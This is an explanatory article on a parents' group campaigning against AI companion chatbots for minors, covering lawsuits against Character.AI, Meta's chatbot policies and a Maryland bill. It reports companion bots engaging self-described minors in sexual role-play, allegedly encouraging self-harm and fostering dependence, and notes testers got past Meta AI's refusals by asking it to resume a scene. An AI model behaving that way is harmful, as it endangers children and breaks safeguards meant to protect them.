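# Mothers Against Media Addiction's campaign against AI companion chatbots for minors

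## MAMA and its turn from social media to AI companions

Mothers Against Media Addiction (MAMA) is an American nonprofit of parents and other volunteers. Julie Scelfo, a former *New York Times* staff writer, founded it in 2024. It campaigns on how smartphones, social media and, since at least May 2025, AI companions affect children. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant, whether by design or because its user treats it that way. MAMA has opposed such chatbots for minors (people under 18) in a public demand to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and before state legislators. Much of this work runs through coalitions that other groups lead, so MAMA did not necessarily write the texts it signed.

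### A parents' group on the model of MADD

In *Media Addiction Is a Big Problem*, an essay from about early 2025, Scelfo traces her activism to a story she had reported ten years earlier about a cluster of suicides on college campuses. She believed that social media had worsened the pressure those students felt to be perfect, and she waited for somebody to act, but by her account nobody did. She had also studied media ecology with the critic Neil Postman at New York University. The field treats media as environments that shape the people living in them. Her three sons encountered smartphones on the playground and even at the pediatrician's office.

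Scelfo modeled MAMA on Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which mothers founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed a 13-year-old girl in California. MADD won legislation that forced many states to raise the drinking age to 21, and it changed what people thought of driving drunk. Scelfo copied its structure of chapters run by local parents and its aim of changing both law and custom. She told the magazine BUST that, as a feminist, she had hesitated over the name because it implied that mothers have to fix everything, though anyone who cares about children can join.

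MAMA launched officially in March 2024, according to the technology news site The Information. The *Washington Post* reported, in an article IBJ also carried, that the Center for Humane Technology was funding it from the start. Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and well-known critic of social media, is the figure behind that nonprofit. At its launch MAMA had a presence in Vermont, New York and New Jersey. By the end of the year it had 28 chapters in 17 states, according to an Associated Press interview with Scelfo published by ABC News as *Insider Q&A*, and a few months later Scelfo counted 32 chapters in 19 states. Chapters were still opening in 2026. In Granby Drummer's *New Granby group tackles childhood screen addiction* (2026), a mother starting one said she kept her daughter's phone on the kitchen counter at night and felt alone in doing so because other parents seemed to set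 no limits.

MAMA first aimed to teach parents how to keep children safe online, get phones out of schools for the whole school day, and win laws that put safeguards on technology. Scelfo thought phone-free schools were the most effective change that could be made immediately. She writes that the Republican governor of Arkansas and the Democratic governor of New York both asked MAMA for help with phone-free legislation. Katie Couric Media's *It's Impossible to Monitor Teen Social Media Use* reported that the group's priorities in Congress were the Kids Online Safety Act and COPPA 2.0, an update of the children's privacy law.

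By using the word "addiction" in its name, the group takes a side in a scientific dispute. The *Washington Post*'s article on the group's launch noted that researchers disagree about whether social media can be addictive. It also cited a 2023 report in which the American Psychological Association found social media neither inherently beneficial nor harmful to young people. The US Surgeon General saw potential for both benefit and harm, but also warned of a profound risk of harm. Scelfo is less cautious. She points to youth suicide and social media use rising together and treats the connection as obvious, but two parallel trends can't establish a connection.

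MAMA's first prominent public action was a rally in early 2024 outside Meta's Manhattan office, where it joined parents, teenagers and officials in support of two New York bills. According to ABC7 New York, the Child Data Protection Act would stop websites from collecting and selling children's data without informed consent, and the SAFE for Kids Act would let users under 18 and their parents opt out of algorithmic feeds and see posts in chronological order instead. Mary Rodee, a MAMA member whose 15-year-old son died by suicide in 2021, spoke about how craving likes affects a developing brain. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Meta, replied that nobody had explained how age verification would work or how the bills would affect news sites and blogs.

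State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Nily Rozic had introduced both bills, and Gounardes turned to MAMA when he needed to rally support. Governor Kathy Hochul signed them on 20 June 2024 (Gounardes, 2024, *Governor Hochul Signs Gounardes and Rozic's Landmark Child Internet Safety Legislation*). Within four months of its launch, MAMA had a working alliance with a New York legislator and had helped pass two state laws, though it is unclear how much it contributed.

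None of this concerned chatbots, but Scelfo's argument was fairly easy to extend to a new product because she had always objected more to how companies build their products than to any particular post or video. In the Associated Press interview, she said parents could not carry the whole responsibility because "the problems are baked into the design of the products".

### What an AI companion is

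*Parents' Ultimate Guide to AI Companions and Relationships*, from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, describes companions as apps that create emotional bonds through ongoing conversation, emotional mimicry and role-play as a friend, mentor or partner. These apps run on a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what should come next based on the conversation so far. The model has no fixed character on its own. A developer turns it into a companion roughly as follows.

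The developer, or often another user, writes a persona with a name, a history, a temperament and a way of talking. The software places this description ahead of the conversation, and the model answers in that character. The software also keeps earlier chats, or notes on them, and feeds them back to the model, so Thursday's chat can include a question about how Tuesday's exam went. The replies use the emotional language of a person, although no person has the feelings they describe. They include statements that the character missed the user or feels hurt, and the user can get a warm response to a confession at any hour.

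People leave a search engine once they have an answer or a list of links, and a good search is short. A social feed does try to hold its users, but mainly by ranking posts that other people made, and the same post may reach millions. An AI companion writes each message for one user, in reply to what that user has just confided, and usually nobody else sees the exchange.

Companies that earn money from subscriptions, advertising or the data in conversations have an interest in long and frequent use. This is true of both social media and AI companion companies, but companion users come back for a character that seems to know and care about them. For a lonely 14-year-old, closing the app can feel like leaving somebody. Some scholars think this makes companions a new kind of problem. At a Brookings (2026) panel, the moderator introduced Gaia Bernstein as having argued that companions are a distinct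 public health crisis rather than a standard matter of technology oversight.

The line between AI companions and general-purpose chatbots is unclear. ChatGPT, for example, is sold for many tasks, but some people confide in it as they would in a friend. In September 2025, the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta as well as the companion specialist Character Technologies. The orders are part of a type of study that has no specific law enforcement purpose, so a company that receives one is not being accused of wrongdoing.

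### The Character.AI cases

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, her lawyers at Tech Justice Law describe the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. Garcia also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which according to the complaint helped develop and finance the product.

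Garcia alleges that her son used the app compulsively, lost sleep, had trouble at school and withdrew from other people. She says that characters sent him romantic and sexual messages, that one urged him to stay loyal to it and avoid "other women", and that the app triggered no meaningful safeguard when he wrote about suicide. Her main legal claims were wrongful death, negligence and product liability. The product liability claim alleged that the design was defective and that the company failed to warn of the danger. Character.AI told CNN that it takes users' safety "very seriously".

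Two more families sued in Texas in December 2024, accusing the company of exposing their children to sexual content and encouraging self-harm and violence. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), the families' lawyers denied that the messages were "hallucinations", the term researchers use for a chatbot's tendency to make things up. The lawyers called the messages "ongoing manipulation and abuse" that resulted from how the company had designed and distributed the product.

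On 21 May 2025 the federal court in Florida granted part of the defendants' motion to dismiss Garcia's suit and denied the rest, allowing the case to proceed, including claims against Google for aiding and abetting. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output because users have a right to receive it, but the court did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the case. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, interprets the order as concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. At this preliminary stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the order contains no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

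On 16 September 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a firm that also represents Sewell's parents, announced three more lawsuits in Colorado and New York. It also alleged that the Google Play store misled parents by rating the app safe for children as young as 13. The same day, a mother who was suing Character.AI testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). She said that the company had pushed her into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, then refused to take part, and that it had compelled her son to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution.

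The cases ended without a trial, so the central claim, that the chatbots drove children to harm themselves, is still an allegation. Garcia had reached an agreement with the company, both founders and Google, according to a filing of 7 January 2026, and the defendants settled four other cases too, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) quotes the filings as describing a settlement "in principle", covering suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are not public. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in early April,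 and no report of either outcome is known.

### The under-18 restriction and the bankruptcy

In October 2025, with these suits pending, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. These conversations with characters, which have no set task or natural end, were the product's main feature. The company did not ban minors entirely. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, noted that it had mentioned offering them other forms of entertainment without explaining what it meant. She also objected that an age limit does not change the incentives behind the design, and that adults are susceptible too.

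Any such limit depends on age assurance, which covers methods of establishing or estimating a user's age, such as checking identity documents or inferring age from behaviour. In its guide, Common Sense Media calls the age restrictions on companion apps weak and says teenagers get past them easily.

A year later, on 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, according to the court notice in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The lawsuits were at most one cause among several. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company also blamed high development costs, as Law360's *Character.AI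 Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

On 2 December 2026 Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winner of its auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The firm would take over the app, brand and models for a little over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and keep the service running. Disney would pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. As of 5 December neither deal is final. The judge hears the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close around the end of the month.

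The sale also revealed that minors' accounts still existed a year after the 2025 restriction, though it is unclear how many were in use. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 21 million US accounts, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors, and that 42 state attorneys general objected to an unrestricted transfer of users' conversations. The company says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts, or data from them, to the buyer.

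### When MAMA took up the issue

Other child-safety groups responded to the lawsuits at once. Common Sense Media (2024) issued a statement on Garcia's suit on 23 October 2024, and Fairplay, which opposes marketing to children, welcomed the Texas suit in its *Statement* (2024) on 10 December. No MAMA statement from those weeks is known. In the Associated Press interview, which dates from after Garcia sued, the reporter asked Scelfo what parents were raising with her and whether any of it was new. She talked about phones, tablets in kindergarten and social media. The agency edited the interview for length, so it may have cut a remark about chatbots, but her early 2025 essay doesn't mention AI either.

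MAMA's earliest known position on AI companions is in a letter of 7 May 2025, which it signed as one of more than 80 organisations telling Meta to withdraw companion bots from minors (Fairplay, 2025). The week before, lawyers had argued in an Orlando courtroom over the dismissal of Garcia's suit, and Common Sense Media had warned that no one under 18 should use AI companions (Fortune, 2025). The letter opens with *Wall Street Journal* reporting about Meta's bots rather than with the Character.AI cases.

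The timing makes it plausible that the lawsuits moved MAMA to act, but MAMA is not known to have given them as its reason. The closest link is *More Young People are Using AI Chatbots. Is it Safe?* (2026), an episode of Clare Duffy's CNN podcast *Terms of Service*. It featured Scelfo and came out on 13 January 2026, six days after the settlement filing. CNN's own description of the episode begins with the families' suits. When MAMA's senior policy director, Mitchell (2026), testified for a Maryland bill that March, the reason she gave at the outset was that technology was threatening her own two children and everyone else's.

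By then the group's older work on schools also covered AI. *Protecting kids from Big Tech* (Hurst, 2026) describes a MAMA handout of eight questions for parents to put to a school that brings in AI. They include whether a child may opt out and what scientific evidence the school has that the product helps students learn.

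## The demand that Meta withdraw companion bots from minors

Fairplay led the effort behind the letter of 7 May 2025, a coalition letter that one or a few groups drafted and many signed. The list of signatories begins with Fairplay, ParentsSOS, Young People's Alliance and Encode AI, then continues alphabetically, with MAMA about halfway down. Fairplay's press release, *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025), quotes all four of those groups and Megan Garcia, but not MAMA. MAMA endorsed the text, but nothing suggests that it wrote any of it. The coalition was politically broad and included the conservative Heritage Foundation, the consumer group Public Citizen and MAMA's early funder, the Center for Humane Technology.

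### The two demands

Fairplay (2025) and its co-signatories told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to immediately stop offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and withdraw any companion that simulates a child or teenager. The second demand would restrict adults too. The signatories were worried about adults acting out sexual scenes with a simulated child, but their wording covers every childlike companion, including nonsexual ones.

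Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal had also written to Zuckerberg, but they asked Meta to withdraw only chatbots that could have sexual or romantic conversations with minors. The coalition's broader demand would also cover a companion that talked to a 14-year-old only about football and homework.

The signatories wrote that no promises, parental controls or guardrails from Meta would be enough, mainly because they distrusted the company. Meta had reportedly told parents that its bots were suitable for all ages while its own staff warned of harm to young users. The signatories also cited a complaint from the states' litigation over Instagram, which alleged that Meta's leaders kept visible like counts and plastic surgery filters for teenagers despite internal research showing that these features hurt them. They made no separate case against parental controls, which they treated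 as one more thing that Meta would have to build and run honestly.

Distrust of Meta might by itself justify outside inspection instead of a ban. The case for a ban depends more on the coalition's other argument, that companion bots are wrong for minors whoever runs them, because they work by creating an emotional bond and minors are more likely to become dependent on it. The evidence for this argument was weaker, because the dependence studies described in the letter were of adults and the signatories inferred that children would cope worse.

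### The *Wall Street Journal*'s tests

Most of the letter's facts about Meta's bots come from The Wall Street Journal's investigation *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025). After hearing about concerns inside Meta, the newspaper's reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months, starting in January. They registered some accounts with Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds, and in other conversations they claimed to be teenagers or adults. They tested both Meta AI, the general-purpose assistant in Meta's apps, and the characters that users build with Meta's tools.

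Both kinds engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, and sometimes escalated it. Meta AI did this with the accounts of 13-year-olds even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers regularly got past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. The reporters also reviewed user-made characters that Meta recommended as popular, and the vast majority accepted sexual scenarios with adults. One popular character posed as a 12-year-old boy and promised an adult man that it would not tell its parents they were dating.

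People familiar with the decisions said that Meta's chatbot proved harder to provoke than its rivals at a hacker conference in 2023, but also more boring. They said product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset about the team's caution, and that the company exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

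A Meta spokesman objected to the reporters' method, calling the use they described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical" and referring to people who spend hours manipulating the product. The objection has some force, because the reporters were looking for failures and their tests don't show how many teenagers have had such a conversation. But the claim about hours of manipulation is hard to reconcile with an internal note by a Meta employee, who wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after a user gave an age of 13.

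Meta nevertheless changed its products before the article came out. It blocked sexual role-play with Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio in the voices of celebrities it had paid. These limits relied on the age in the account. In the newspaper's last tests, Meta AI still often engaged in sexual role-play with users who merely said they were underage. According to the article, Zuckerberg had also agreed, after long lobbying by staff, to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters.

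The coalition's letter mentions none of these changes. If the restriction on user-made characters worked, the bot a 13-year-old could reach most easily in May 2025 was Meta AI, which Meta presents as an assistant. The signatories counted it as a companion because of how it behaved in the tests.

### Meta's internal chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, three months after MAMA signed the letter, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". MAMA's position therefore can't have come from this report, and MAMA is not known to have commented on it.

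The 200-plus-page document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. It allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and, in one example, to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. It did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and it stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal.

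Meta could blame a bad conversation in the April tests on a tester who had pushed the bot, but in this document its own employees had written that romantic talk with a child was permissible. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and contrary to company policy, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to share the revised version.

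Later that month Meta made what a spokesperson called "interim changes". The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that teenagers would be limited to characters focused on education and creativity, and would lose access to ones such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". This seems to conflict with the earlier report that Zuckerberg had approved barring teen accounts from user-made characters. Meta may have applied that ban late or incompletely.

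Ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025), from both parties, responded within days, sending Zuckerberg eleven questions on 19 August. They asked whether Meta would commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children, how long it thought a minor should spend with a chatbot, and whether it would rule out targeted advertising to under-18s. On 8 September Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Meta to keep minors away from all its chatbots, as he had in 2023. His request was broader than the coalition's because it clearly included the assistant. It was also less final, since Meta could let minors back in once it had shown that the chatbots did not endanger their privacy and safety.

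Common Sense Media (2025), which had signed the May letter, published its own tests on 28 August and advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. This advice was not a position of the coalition or of MAMA.

### Chatbot conversations as advertising data

MAMA signed a second letter about Meta's chatbots on 30 October 2025, this time to the FTC. The Center for Digital Democracy and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) head the list of 36 signatories. EPIC's press release, *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta's Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025), quotes only those two groups, so MAMA again signed without being quoted.

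Meta had announced on 1 October that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI to personalise advertising and content. Facebook and Instagram already chose ads and posts by estimating each user's interests from signals such as likes and follows. Somebody who asked a bot about running shoes might then see advertisements for them. Meta could use a confession about loneliness or weight in the same way. The signatories complained that Meta offered users no way to opt out.

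According to EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), the plan conflicted with a 2020 FTC order that requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new practice, document its safeguards and avoid misrepresenting how private users' information is. The signatories also considered the plan unfair and deceptive under general consumer law, because people do not expect a company to make money from a private chat unless it clearly tells them. They asked the FTC to investigate and to make Meta suspend the plan in the meantime.

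Much of this applies to users of any age, but the signatories gave two reasons for singling out minors. First, people tell chatbots intimate things, partly because of the bots' friendly, non-judgmental personas, and a feed that uses these disclosures to hold a teenager's attention could reinforce unhealthy behaviour. Second, the FTC had proposed in 2023 to stop Meta from monetising minors' data, except for limited security purposes, but later put the proposal on hold. The signatories asked the agency to finish it. They also wanted the use of chatbot conversations to require explicit consent from adults and to be banned entirely for minors.

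They gave no evidence of what Meta itself does with teenagers' chats, which weakens the argument. But the worry connects to the May letter. If what children tell a bot in confidence improves advertising, Meta has a financial reason to want them to confide in it, as well as to spend time with it.

### How far Meta has met the demands

As of early December 2026 Meta has met the first demand in part, and there is no sign that it has met the second.

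After the interim changes of August 2025, Meta turned to parental controls, which the coalition had already rejected as a remedy. On 17 October, Meta executives Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics their teenagers discussed. Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI itself or read the full chats. Teenagers would keep access to the characters unless their parents intervened.

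On 23 January 2026, an update to Mosseri and Wang's October post said that Meta would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide within weeks. The pause covers users who give a teenager's birthday and those whom Meta's age prediction technology identifies as probable teenagers. Blocking access no longer depends on a parent, so the pause is the closest Meta has come to what the letter asked for.

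But the company called the pause temporary. It is developing a version of the characters for teenagers that will stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026). No relaunch is known so far. A relaunch would contradict the first demand even if the new characters never flirt, because the coalition wanted no companions for minors at all.

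It is unclear how much the letter contributed to the pause. Meta said it was pausing because it was building a better product. The announcement also came ten days before a jury trial in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over harm to children.

The other gap is Meta AI, which teenagers can still use. Meta says it has trained the assistant not to have sexual or romantic conversations with them. If the training works, it addresses the worst of the *Journal*'s findings, but a 15-year-old could still use the assistant as a companion by confiding in it every night.

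In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents when a teenager may be thinking about suicide or self-harm. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), an AI system flags such chats and a person reviews each one. Meta then alerts the parent, even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The alerts started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and they reach only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reports that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled in a year, but we can't tell from this what share of teenagers are enrolled. In October Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app, where parents can again see topics but not conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

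Meta's self-harm alerts to parents could save a life, but they leave teenagers talking to the bot, so they do not meet the demand for withdrawal. In its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026), Fairplay, speaking for itself and not for MAMA, called the alerts a step in the right direction but saw little reason to trust that they would work as advertised.

Meta has announced nothing that would satisfy the coalition's second demand, that it remove childlike characters. In 2025 some user-made characters that had presented themselves as underage began to call themselves "ageless", though the *Journal* found that they sometimes still presented themselves as underage. Adults could still have romantic role-play with characters of high-school age. Meta told Reuters that its policies prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors.

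A court has since ordered narrower versions of both demands. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the New Mexico case that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites expert testimony that both adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, Meta must now prohibit users under 18 from romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and prohibit adults from prompting the bots to simulate such interactions with a minor. The judge was unsympathetic to the argument that users were misusing the product, noting that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet seemed surprised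 that people did not use its chatbots as intended.

The New Mexico judge's order applies only in that state and does not restrict non-romantic companions. It sets no deadline for the new measures, and Meta has said it will appeal, as PBS reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

On 26 August, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement with 51 attorneys general, under which it would pay the states up to $17 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. The deal needed court approval. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists terms that include time limits and an independent auditor, but nothing on chatbots. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, regretted that the deal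 lacked his state's ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors.

Scelfo told the same reporter that the settlement was "great news to wake up to" but considered the sum inadequate compared with the tobacco settlement. In her published remarks, she did not mention the new settlement's lack of chatbot terms, but said that only "adequate regulation and enforcement" stops such companies.

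## What MAMA argues: product safety, the Maryland testimony and a ban on AI toys

Scelfo's call for "adequate regulation" does not specify what the regulation should contain. MAMA's fullest known answer is the testimony that Mitchell (2026), an attorney and MAMA's senior policy director, gave to a committee of the Maryland House of Delegates on 3 March 2026. She spoke in support of HB1250, a bill to regulate chatbots of all kinds. The testimony was MAMA's own, whereas other groups led the letters to Meta and the FTC.

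### The argument from product safety

Mitchell first argues that social media reached children before lawmakers had made sure it was safe, and that this led to a national emergency in youth mental health. She says companies chose their data practices and algorithms to maximise profit, and that their internal documents show the harm was not accidental. She argues that AI products now bring greater risks, and that parents need lawmakers' help "because the problem is at the product design level". A parent can take away a phone at bedtime but can't change how a chatbot replies to a lonely child. Mitchell concludes that AI should have to meet safety rules, as cribs, car seats and cars do.

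The claim about social media is the weakest part of the argument because Mitchell cites no study showing how much of a national rise in depression a particular feature caused. Internal documents can't establish this, although they can show that a company picked the feature to hold attention, and even that its staff knew it hurt some teenagers.

A lawmaker could still accept her recommendation while believing only that social media may have hurt some children and that checking a new product first is easier than repairing the damage. Deciding what to check is harder. An inspector can measure the gap between the bars of a crib, and every crib of that model has the same gap, but a chatbot writes different replies to different children. A reply that is harmless on its own may also do damage as the hundredth in a conversation with a child who has stopped seeing friends.

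Parents also have a little more control than Mitchell implies. In OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025), the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi points out that many popular platforms now have parental controls. But these don't work when a child uses a chatbot anonymously, without an account.

Mitchell also compares AI to liquor, casinos and pornography, which the law keeps from children altogether. This comparison supports a different policy from crib standards, which let children use a product once it is safe enough. A drinking age is based on the view that no version of the product is suitable for them. Mitchell does not choose between these approaches. HB1250 followed the safety-standard approach, and MAMA later called for a ban on AI toys.

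### Old material in the testimony

AI companions are a small part of what Mitchell said. She objected that social media companies build in chatbots that exploit children's search for companionship, that "imaginary friend" bots reach children with little indication that they are not real, and that companies market unlicensed bots as therapy. Her other concerns were cheating at school, misinformation, pornography, sextortion and apps that produce fake nude pictures.

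Some of Mitchell's testimony was out of date when she gave it. She said Character.AI had announced "last week" that it would no longer allow minors to use its products, but the company had made its announcement more than four months earlier and was ending only open-ended chat for minors. She said a 2023 interview with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton took place "last year", and that ChatGPT and similar products had been in the public consciousness for about two years, although ChatGPT had been available for more than three. Of her nine references, three are from 2023, five are from 2024 and one has no date.

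The most likely explanation is that MAMA reused a text from late 2024 and partly updated it in autumn 2025. If so, the group may have been worried about chatbots before May 2025, when it took its earliest known public position on AI companions.

MAMA could have given the committee a stronger case, though these slips do not refute its argument. The only reference about an AI companion is an article on Italy's 2023 data ban against the app Replika, and none of the references is a study of how chatbots affect children. The references also leave out the *Wall Street Journal*'s tests of Meta's bots and the Reuters report on Meta's internal rules, which were both much more relevant to her point about design.

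### What HB1250 would have required

The Maryland General Assembly's bill, *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people use through ordinary language and that adapts its responses to what they enter. That includes companion apps, general-purpose chatbots and probably many customer service bots.

The bill would have required companies to keep a warning on the screen that the chatbot is not human. A second warning, which the user would have had to respond to, would have appeared at the start, after every hour of continuous use and whenever the user questioned how the chatbot works. Companies would have had to run safety tests every month and publish the findings. The bill would have barred them from selling chat logs, using them to target advertisements, or training a chatbot on what users type without their explicit consent. It would have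 prohibited chatbots that give medical, legal or financial advice in violation of licensing laws.

The liability rules matched Mitchell's argument most closely. HB1250 would have treated chatbots as products, so that users could sue over design defects. It would also have allowed strict liability, so an injured person would not have had to prove the company was careless. People affected by a violation could have sued for themselves (a private right of action), and if the company had knowingly broken the law, a court could have added punitive damages of up to three times the actual loss.

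This would have settled whether product liability law applies to a chatbot, a question Megan Garcia's lawyers had to argue in Florida. A family would still have had to show that the chatbot caused their child's death.

The bill's only rule specifically for minors required a parent's written consent before a company could train a chatbot on what a child under 13 had typed or process the child's other personal data. Minors aged 13 or older would have had the same protections as adults. The bill did not bar minors from using AI companions or directly prohibit romantic role-play between them, so it was much less strict on access than the letter to Meta that MAMA had signed ten months earlier.

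The "not human" warnings may also fail to address the problem. They would help a child who believes a person is on the other end, but a teenager can know that a character is software and still be attached to it.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) estimated that enforcement would cost about $523,000 in the first year, for five additional staff in the attorney general's office. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* lists Fairplay and EPIC among the bill's supporters at the hearing, and the Maryland Tech Council, the Motion Picture Association and trade groups for the wireless and computer industries among its opponents. In *Testimony of the Consumer Federation of America*, Winters (2026) called the bill "straightforward" and argued that it would protect the promise of innovative products.

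HB1250 did not pass. HB952, a narrower bill on companion chatbots that the same committee heard on the same afternoon, got further. The House passed it by 123 votes to 4 on 21 March, as Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2026) records. Maryland Tech Council's *Sine Die Final Session Report* (2026) says the council generally supported HB952 until the House broadened it, partly by making companion chatbots count as products in liability suits. The council then opposed it. The Senate Finance Committee discussed the bill but never voted on it, and it died when the session ended on 13 April.

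One chamber passed a bill containing the idea at the centre of MAMA's argument, though MAMA has no known position on that bill. The bill lost an industry supporter because of that idea, but it is unclear whether this was why the Senate dropped it.

### What research shows about young users

In January 2026, Clare Duffy interviewed Scelfo on CNN's *Terms of Service*. According to the list of questions published with the video (CNN, 2026), Duffy asked what Scelfo made of the argument that chatbots help people work through cognitive processes, whether she worried about her own children being left behind, and which policies she wanted from lawmakers. No transcript of Scelfo's answers is known, but there is some research on the objections raised in the first two questions.

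Teenagers' use of AI companions is clearly common, but the best-known figure doesn't show how many have a continuing relationship with a chatbot, which is what MAMA is worried about. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The survey counted apps built for companionship, as well as general-purpose chatbots when teenagers used them for personal conversation. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots of any kind. Companion users can't outnumber chatbot users, so the two surveys must have counted differently.

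The evidence for unsafe output is fairly strong. Common Sense Media, with help from clinicians at Stanford, has tested chatbots by posing as teenagers. In November 2025 it and Stanford psychiatrists warned teenagers against using popular chatbots for mental health support, which NewsNation covered in *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. A few failures in such a test are enough to show that a safeguard is unreliable. But, like the *Journal*'s tests of Meta's bots, these tests don't show how often real teenagers get unsafe replies, or what happens to those who do.

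Showing that companions make young people worse off is much harder. The Virginia review describes cases of delusional spirals, emotional dependence and suicide, especially after long use. These cases are serious, but we can't tell from them how common such harm is. If a survey found that heavy users were lonelier, we wouldn't know from that alone whether the chatbot had isolated them or they had turned to it because they were already lonely.

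Interviews suggest the second explanation is true for at least some of them. For Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026), researchers spoke to 30 people aged 14 to 22 about using tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for emotional support. Some adamantly opposed it, while others regularly used it to cope. In a companion report on the risks, Hopelab explains that teenagers turn to AI because it can feel more available and less judgmental than people. Some said they could not count on human support, or that AI sometimes gave them better advice. According to the same report, about 20% of 13- to 22-year-olds seek mental health advice from AI.

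Thirty interviews can't show how common these experiences are or whether the support worked, but they do show what a ban might take away. A 16-year-old with nobody to talk to at night would lose something she values and might not find a person to replace it.

Dr. Ice, a clinician, told the Child Mind Institute that a teenager can use a bot to explore questions of identity that might not feel safe to raise elsewhere, and that some children enjoy inventing characters with elaborate histories. The institute also warns that time with bots can leave children with less practice in getting along with real people, which is harder. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers*, a social worker who studies the subject says that whether AI is good or bad for young people depends on the tool, the young person, the purpose and the safeguards. AI may help someone find words for a feeling,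 the social worker says, but it should not replace a clinician or a trusted adult.

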